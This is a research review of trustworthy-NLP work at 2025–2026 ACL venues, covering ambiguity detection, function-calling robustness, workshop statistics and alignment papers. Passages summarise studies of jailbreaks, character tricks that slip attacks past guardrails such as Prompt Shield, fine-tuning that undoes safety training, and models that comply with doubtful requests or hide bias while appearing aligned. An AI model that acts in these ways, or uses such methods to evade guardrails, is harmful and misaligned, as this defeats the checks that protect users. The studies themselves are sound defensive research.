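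Liu and colleagues do not regard self-correction as moral reasoning. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) goes further, using tests of behavior and internal states to argue that models are not morally sensitive and make poor use of outside feedback. The two positions are compatible, since a model can produce fairer answers on request without understanding why they are fairer. That may be enough for a developer who controls the instruction.

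### Spotting ambiguous questions from disagreeing answers

Some bad answers result from ambiguous questions. "Who is the original artist of Sound of Silence?" could refer to the 1966 Simon & Garfunkel album or Dami Im's 2016 Eurovision song. A trustworthy system would ask which one the user meant, but a model asked directly whether a question is ambiguous does little better than chance.

Shi, Castellucci and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, look at the answers instead. They give the model a question with some background text, ask it for every plausible answer, and repeat this many times. They then count how often each answer comes up and calculate the entropy,

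$$H(q) = -\sum_a p(a|q)\,\log p(a|q),$$

where $p(a|q)$ is the share of answer $a$ among all the answers to question $q$. If the model always gives the same answer, the entropy is 0. If two answers come up equally often, it is 1 (with logarithms to base 2).

High entropy can mean either that the question has two meanings or that the model doesn't know the answer and is guessing. To separate these cases, the team recalculates the entropy after dropping rare answers, which are more likely to be wrong, at several cutoffs. A random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote, learns which patterns indicate ambiguity. It needs only six labeled questions, which the team reuses in different orders and combinations to generate hundreds of training cases.

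The table gives the accuracy in percent with Llama-2-70B on three datasets: general questions (ASQA), finance (PACIFIC) and conversations about stories (Abg-CoQA).

| Method | ASQA | PACIFIC | Abg-CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 50.8 | 53.6 | 47.0 |
| Simple entropy cutoff | 61.6 | 59.9 | 62.0 |
| Random forest | 64.6 | 61.6 | 70.8 |
| Small model trained on the full dataset | 73.1 | 73.3 | 75.1 |

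Most of the gain comes from looking at the answers at all. The random forest clearly beats the simple cutoff only on Abg-CoQA, because results on the other two datasets varied by 2 to 4 points between runs. Ordinary training still works better when there are plenty of labeled questions.

Those figures also depend on the system having the right background text. When it had to find its own passages for ASQA, accuracy dropped to 58.6%. Shi and colleagues call the decline slight, based on the F1 score rather than accuracy. But the paper's precision and recall imply that about 57% of the ASQA questions are ambiguous. Flagging every question would therefore be nearly as accurate, so the method had almost no practical value in this more realistic setting.

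The confidence scores improved more. On ASQA, the average gap between the system's confidence and its accuracy was 10 percentage points, compared with 20 for the best alternative. This result matters because most methods for estimating confidence assume that each question has one right answer. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) later showed that such methods do little better than chance on ambiguous questions.

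Generating many answers to every question is also slow. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible shortcut, detecting ambiguity from a few of a model's neurons, sometimes just one, while the model is still processing the question.

### Agents that call software functions

An agent is a model that uses software through function calls, which are structured commands such as a request to a weather service specifying the place and number of days. A mistake in a call can lead to a wrong action, not just a wrong sentence. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, tested how easily harmless changes cause agents to make such mistakes.

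They took 200 requests from the Berkeley function calling leaderboard, a widely used benchmark, and ran two tests. In the first, they reworded each request without changing its meaning. In the second, they kept the original requests but added similar functions to the agent's toolkit, increasing its average size from 2.7 to 5.6 functions.

All nine models scored between 90.5% and 97.5% on the original requests and between 76.5% and 85% on the reworded ones. However, 70% to 90% of the errors were mismatches in the values the models filled in, and flaws in the benchmark caused most of these. For one weather question, the benchmark accepted "Miami", "Miami, Florida" or "FL" as the place. When the reworded request mentioned "Miami,FL", models filled in "Miami, FL" and the benchmark marked them wrong.

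Qwen2.5-72B, the best model, lost 12.5 points. If every mismatch was harmless, the real loss was about 1 to 4 points. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor suggest scoring by meaning instead of exact wording, but they did not rescore the results, so the true figure is unknown.

The larger toolkits caused smaller drops, of 1% to 8%, but these reflected real mistakes. When asked for Manchester United's Premier League ranking, one agent fetched the whole league table even though a function for a single team was available. The test was also mild, adding about three functions, whereas an agent that fixes software on GitHub may have some 1,200 to choose from, usually narrowed to a shortlist. With 200 requests, a one-point difference is two requests, and the extra functions sometimes fixed earlier errors by chance. One row of results also appears to contain an error, since Claude 3.5 Haiku has the same three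 scores as GPT-4o-mini but different percentage drops.

Scores on function calling have since risen quickly, but common metrics reward a model for making a call even when it is unsure, as Broecker, del Rosario and colleagues (2026) point out in *The "I Don't Know" Filter*. They propose a metric that counts the harm from wrong calls and a small add-on filter that blocks uncertain calls.

### How the organizers classified the papers

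Gupta and colleagues sorted all 144 papers from the workshop's six editions under six labels. One author labeled every paper from its title and abstract, and two models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Amazon's Nova Lite 2.0, did so with the same instructions. All three agreed completely on 87 papers. For the rest, the author made the final decision after looking at the models' labels.

The table shows the final counts for the last two editions and how well each model agreed with the human before that second look. Cohen's kappa measures this agreement. It is 0 when two labelers agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree.

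| Label | 2025 papers | 2026 papers | Kappa, Claude | Kappa, Nova |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 14 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Robustness | 8 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Fairness | 7 | 6 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Ethics and safety | 3 | 9 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Explainability | 2 | 13 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Privacy | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

A paper could have several labels or none. In 2025, four papers had none, and only one, a study of how models respond to false claims in a prompt, had two.

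The count of three safety papers out of 38 seems low for a workshop on trust mostly because of how the categories are defined. The instructions put jailbreaks, red teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and defenses under robustness. Ethics and safety covers alignment with human values, guardrails, harmful content and moral reasoning. So Kim and Cho's paper counts as robustness, and Liu and colleagues' as ethics and safety. A paper about stopping harmful answers to jailbreaks fits both categories, and Claude gave both labels to five of the eight robustness papers. Counting those five would raise the safety total for 2025 from three to eight.

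This overlap helps explain why the safety label has the lowest kappa. The survey also reports that the models matched the human on more than 90% of individual decisions, but high agreement is easy to reach because most papers lack any given label and labelers agree whenever they both leave it off. Two people who each gave the safety label to 20 of the 144 papers at random would agree on about 76% of the 144. One person's judgment settled the disagreements in the second look.

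The survey's descriptions of individual papers also need checking. It cites Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor as an example of safety guarantees for an agent's whole sequence of actions, but their paper scores individual function calls and offers no safety guarantees.

### The 2026 workshop in San Diego

The sixth edition met at ACL 2026 in San Diego and was the largest so far, with 41 papers in the proceedings. Explainability rose from 2 papers to 13, and ethics and safety from 3 to 9, though the survey's running text gives 11 and 8. The rise in safety papers is less certain because agreement on that label was low.

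Explainability had also been the main subject in 2021 and 2022, but the methods have changed. The early papers mostly tried to show which parts of a text had led a model to its decision. Many of the 2026 papers directly examine or alter a model's internal states. Zacharie Bugaud, for example, found that changing the activity in a single layer easily made a model get facts wrong but rarely corrected its existing errors.

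Several of the safety papers examined how alignment can be uneven or short-lived. Bugaud found that open models' compliance with ethically doubtful requests varied widely by subject, from 15% for human trafficking to 86% for the design of surveillance systems. Yavuz Faruk Bakman and colleagues proved that a model can pass every test of its outputs and still become severely misaligned after one harmless-looking training update. Gupta and colleagues use this result to illustrate the growth of safety research, but they ultimately labelled the paper only as robustness.

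## How ACL in July and EMNLP in November compared

NAACL was the smallest of the three conferences, and the other two each received more than two and a half times as many papers. The ACL conference met in Vienna from 27 July to 1 August 2025, and EMNLP met in Suzhou, China, from 4 to 9 November. The table compares NAACL's figures with those in ACL's *The 63rd Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2025) and *The 2025 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing* (2025).

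| | NAACL | ACL | EMNLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions, including earlier cycles | 3,246 (estimate) | 8,360 | 8,174 |
| Papers that authors committed | 1,647 | 5,356 or 5,501 | 4,512 |
| Main conference | 719 | 1,699 | 1,811 |
| Findings | 477 | 1,392 | 1,417 |
| Accepted, % of submissions | 37 | 37 | 39.5 |
| Accepted, % of committed papers | 73 | 56–58 | 72 |

NAACL's total adds the 147 papers from earlier reviewing cycles to the estimated 3,099 from October, because the other two totals also include earlier cycles. ACL's proceedings give two different totals for committed papers, so the last row shows a range. The overall acceptance rates were close, but ACL's chairs rejected a larger share of submissions. About half of NAACL's authors withheld their papers after seeing the reviews, compared with about a third of ACL's. Authors may be more willing to commit a weak paper to ACL, the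 most prestigious of the three conferences.

More than half of the papers submitted in EMNLP's cycle lacked at least one review at the deadline. The chairs identified 69 reviewers who had submitted none of their reviews despite reminders, and rejected papers those reviewers had co-written.

*HalluCitation Matters* (2026), a study of made-up references, counted slightly fewer papers at each conference, for example 1,405 in EMNLP's Findings. It found made-up references in nearly 300 papers from the 2024 and 2025 conferences and their workshops.

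### Where safety papers were to go

A call for papers lists a conference's topics, which help determine who reviews each paper. NAACL's *Second Call for Main Conference Papers* lists no topic for safety or alignment. The nearest are "Ethics, Bias, and Fairness" and "Interpretability and Analysis of Models for NLP". The list in ACL's call, *The 63rd Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, is nearly identical.

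EMNLP's call lists "Safety and Alignment in LLMs" first, keeps ethics, bias and fairness as a separate topic, and adds one for agents. A jailbreak paper therefore had an obvious topic at EMNLP, while at NAACL it had to go under either ethics or a general topic such as machine learning.

It is not clear whether this changed what EMNLP published, because ACL and EMNLP give separate figures only for their special themes, not for safety papers. ACL's theme was how well models generalize to unfamiliar data. It drew 128 submissions, of which the main conference accepted 41 and Findings 33. EMNLP's theme was work with other disciplines. It had 100 committed papers, of which the main conference accepted 41 and Findings 32.

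ACL also covered alignment, though it had no dedicated topic for it. One of its five panels was on the alignment of language models, and Verena Rieser of Google DeepMind gave a keynote called "Whose Gold? Re-imagining Alignment for Truly Beneficial AI".

### A best paper on why alignment comes undone

NAACL's judges gave no prize to a paper on alignment training. ACL's committee chose 39 winners from 117 nominations and named *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) one of the four best papers. Its preprint appeared in June 2024 (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024), four months before NAACL's deadline, so the subject was already known when NAACL's judges met.

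In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Alignment comes later and uses far less data, and Ji and colleagues argue that this difference makes alignment easy to undo. They call this tendency elasticity and divide it into two effects. Resistance means that a pretrained model tends to keep its original behavior. Rebound means that the more thoroughly developers align a model, the faster it returns to that behavior when someone trains it in the opposite direction.

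The extreme case is "inverse alignment", in which training an aligned model on a dataset much smaller than the one used to align it makes it almost indistinguishable from the model before alignment.

The argument relies on a known link between prediction and compression. A program can store text compactly if it gives likely words short codes and unlikely words long ones. A word with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and a word with a probability of 1/8 takes three. A whole text $x$ takes about

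$$L(x) = \sum_k -\log_2 p(x_k \mid x_0,\ldots,x_{k-1})$$

bits, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each word after seeing the ones before it. Pretraining minimizes this same sum. Ji and colleagues therefore treat a language model as a compression program, and measure how well it has learned a dataset by how far it can shrink it.

The paper simplifies the model considerably to make the mathematics manageable. It treats all text as zeros and ones, and the possible responses as a tree with each branch weighted by how common it is. A model of limited size can capture only the top layers of the tree. When it learns several datasets, each contributes to the weights in proportion to its size.

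The main theorem concerns three datasets: a large one for pretraining ($D_1$), a smaller one for alignment ($D_2$) and a very small one for later fine-tuning ($D_3$). Let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how badly the model compresses the first two, after an adjustment for scale. Then

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}, \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|},$$

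where $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". As fine-tuning data is added, the model gets worse at both datasets, but it loses the alignment data about $k$ times as fast. If the pretraining data is a thousand times larger, alignment deteriorates on the order of a thousand times faster.

Ji and colleagues compare this to a region with one big city and some villages. To maximize total output, the region spends its limited resources on the city first. They also compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, so a spring a thousand times stiffer than the other stretches a thousandth as far. Stiffness corresponds to the size of a dataset, and stretch corresponds to how far the model's behavior moves away from that dataset.

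In experiments on models of several types and sizes, further fine-tuning made the aligned models' performance fall quickly until they returned to their pretraining behavior, then much more slowly. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. If that trend continues, alignment will become easier to undo as developers scale up models and pretraining data.

These experiments matter more than the theorem for the claim that models go *back* to their earlier behavior. According to the theorem, additional fine-tuning also makes the model slightly worse at the pretraining data. The model therefore loses its alignment much faster than its pretraining, which is not quite the same as returning to where it started.

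Another weakness of the theory is that it treats the model as if it had learned all three datasets together, with only their sizes mattering. Real training happens in stages, and the latest stage has a disproportionate influence, which is why a small alignment dataset can change a model at all. The definition of $\gamma$ also seems to have a sign error. The formula subtracts the compression rate from a constant, so larger values should mean better compression, but according to the text, smaller values do. The theorem makes sense only with the text's interpretation, which is the one used above.

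A model with more alignment training rebounds faster, but it also starts further from its original behavior, like a spring that has been stretched further. The faster rebound doesn't mean that the extra training leaves the model less safe than it would otherwise have been.

The paper fits well with the NAACL study by Chen, Perin and colleagues, which found that much of safety alignment can be reproduced by adjusting a model's last step. Ji and colleagues offer a reason why alignment stays shallow. The practical problem is greatest for open models, since anyone who downloads one can fine-tune it.

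### The other prizewinners

Another of ACL's best papers, "Fairness through Difference Awareness" by Angelina Wang and colleagues, argues that a fair model should sometimes treat groups differently. For example, a model asked about the risk of breast cancer should give different figures for men and women. The team built a benchmark of eight scenarios with 16,000 questions and tested ten models. The benchmark separates questions about facts, questions about values, and questions about mere associations between groups and traits. Wang and colleagues found that recognizing relevant differences is a distinct part of fairness, so a model can do well on ordinary bias tests and still fail to recognize them. The questions about values are the difficult ones, because people disagree over which differences should count.

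A third winner, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), is less directly connected to trust. It reports that when a model picks one of many possible answers, its choice leans from the typical answer towards an ideal that the model has absorbed, including on public health and economic trends. This could mislead someone who asks a model what is normal and gets an answer closer to what is desirable. The remaining best paper, on Native Sparse Attention, is about making models process long texts more efficiently.

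The Allen School (2026) at the University of Washington reported that infini-gram mini, a tool that searches internet-scale collections of text for exact phrases, won EMNLP's Best Paper Award. The tool is relevant to trustworthiness because researchers who can search a model's training data have a better chance of explaining the model's behavior or noticing that the data included test answers.

Alignment and fairness were much more prominent among ACL's best papers than among NAACL's or EMNLP's. These awards reflect a small number of judges' decisions, and ACL's committee had far more papers to choose from than NAACL's.

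### Reasoning models and model internals

Reasoning models create a new safety problem because they write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, and those steps can contain harmful material even if the final answer is a refusal. SafeChain, a paper at ACL, studies the safety of these models. The subject appeared in Vienna and not in Albuquerque largely because of timing. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, a month before NAACL's deadline. The open model DeepSeek-R1, which outsiders could study in detail, followed in January 2025, a few weeks before ACL's deadline of 15 February.

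Whether reasoning makes a model harder to attack depends on the attack. At an ACL workshop in Vienna (*Proceedings of the First Workshop on LLM Security (LLMSEC)*, 2025), Arjun Krishna and colleagues compared reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models. Attacks succeeded 42.5% of the time against the reasoning models and 45.5% against the others. The differences were much larger for some individual attacks. The reasoning models did up to 32 points worse against an attack that explores many branching prompts, and about 30 points better against one that tries to insert malicious code into web pages. A different selection of attacks could easily have reversed the overall result.

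Other papers studied models' internals to find out how safety training works or fails. Chak Tou Leong and colleagues argued at ACL that safety mechanisms tend to rely heavily on the chat template, the fixed text that a chatbot's software places around the user's message. If so, attackers could target this small part of the input to change whether a model refuses.

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao et al., 2025), another ACL paper, examined why models that seem unbiased when asked directly still show stereotypes in word-association tests. It found that alignment makes this hidden bias worse. When a text may or may not refer to race, an aligned model is less likely than an unaligned one to represent race in its early stages of processing, so its safeguards are probably never triggered. A developer who tested a model only with direct questions would conclude that alignment had worked.

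At EMNLP, Yihuai Hong and colleagues tested unlearning, training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. According to Gupta and colleagues' summary of the result, unlearning methods barely change the internal traces of a concept and mostly suppress them while the model is answering. The knowledge can still be recovered. At NAACL, Layer-AdvPatcher defended a model by having it unlearn its own harmful answers. A low attack success rate for a defense like this would not show that the model had lost the underlying knowledge.

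These papers do not establish a shift towards model internals during 2025. Three of the NAACL papers already worked with internals: SafeQuant read a model's gradients, Layer-AdvPatcher altered individual layers, and Chen, Perin and colleagues isolated the last step. A handful of examples from some 7,500 papers could also support almost any trend. The rise in explainability papers at TrustNLP is better evidence, but that workshop is small and the rise came only in 2026. In one of the 2026 papers, Shivam Ratnakar and Kartikeya Vats found that refusal depends on a direction in the model's internal activity, which can be adjusted to weaken or strengthen refusal.

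### The first workshop on LLM security

The Vienna workshop was the first under its name and published 15 papers. Several concern guardrails, separate programs that screen a model's inputs or outputs, and report mostly discouraging results.

William Hackett and colleagues tried to get attacks past six such systems, including Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield and Meta's Prompt Guard. They altered characters in the text or used an algorithm to find small changes that would fool the detector, and in some cases succeeded every time. Panuthep Tasawong and colleagues found one likely reason for such weaknesses. Guardrails often rely on keywords that happened to appear in harmful prompts in their training data, so they do much worse when the keywords change. Gauri Kholkar and Ratinder Ahuja found that detectors of prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads) both missed attacks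 and blocked harmless text.

Pierre Le Jeune and colleagues collected publicly reported incidents involving AI agents, checked whether existing guardrails would have prevented them, and found a significant gap in their coverage. Misinformation was the most common hazard, and reputational damage was the most common harm to the companies involved. A filter built to catch jailbreaks would do little to prevent either. Together with the NAACL audit of four commercial classifiers, these papers make a fairly strong case against relying on a filter alone.

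Kathleen Fraser and colleagues studied a problem similar to the one Ji and colleagues studied. Fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training even if the new data is harmless, so a developer may release a less safe model without knowing it. Fraser and colleagues found that measurements of this damage varied surprisingly with trivial changes to the experiment. A single fine-tuning run is therefore weak evidence of how much safety a model has lost, and comparisons between papers need particular care.

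### Languages other than English

Two of the workshop's papers dealt with attacks in several languages. One team translated harmful prompts into seven languages and found that models were more likely to comply when the prompt was given as an image of text. The effect was strongest in languages with less training data, such as Slovenian, Czech and Valencian. The other team built a guardrail meant to cover 132 languages.

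Such work is still unusual. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at EMNLP, reviewed nearly 300 safety publications from ACL's conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024. It found that the gap between English and other languages was growing. Even languages with plenty of data received little attention, and researchers rarely studied a language other than English on its own. The review doesn't cover the 2025 conferences, so it can't show whether NAACL's multicultural theme made a difference.

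### A comparison across six years

Gupta and colleagues also compared the TrustNLP workshop with the main tracks of ACL, NAACL, EMNLP and EACL, the conference of ACL's European chapter. They collected papers from 2021 to 2026 whose titles contained at least one of 30 terms, such as "bias", "jailbreak" or "hallucination". They used Claude Sonnet 5 to sort the resulting 2,169 papers under the survey's six labels. The mix of topics varied somewhat between conferences, and the workshop's mix was close to their average.

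The comparison pools six years, so it does not show how NAACL differed from ACL and EMNLP in 2025 alone. The conferences also did not all meet every year, so their totals cover different sets of years. The title search also affects the result. It may well have missed *REL-A.I.*, the NAACL runner-up on how far people rely on a model, because that paper's title contains none of the terms the survey names. The workshop's own papers did not have to pass this search.

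No person checked the labels for the 2,169 papers. The labels for ethics and safety are probably the least reliable, because Claude and a person agreed least on them for the workshop papers.
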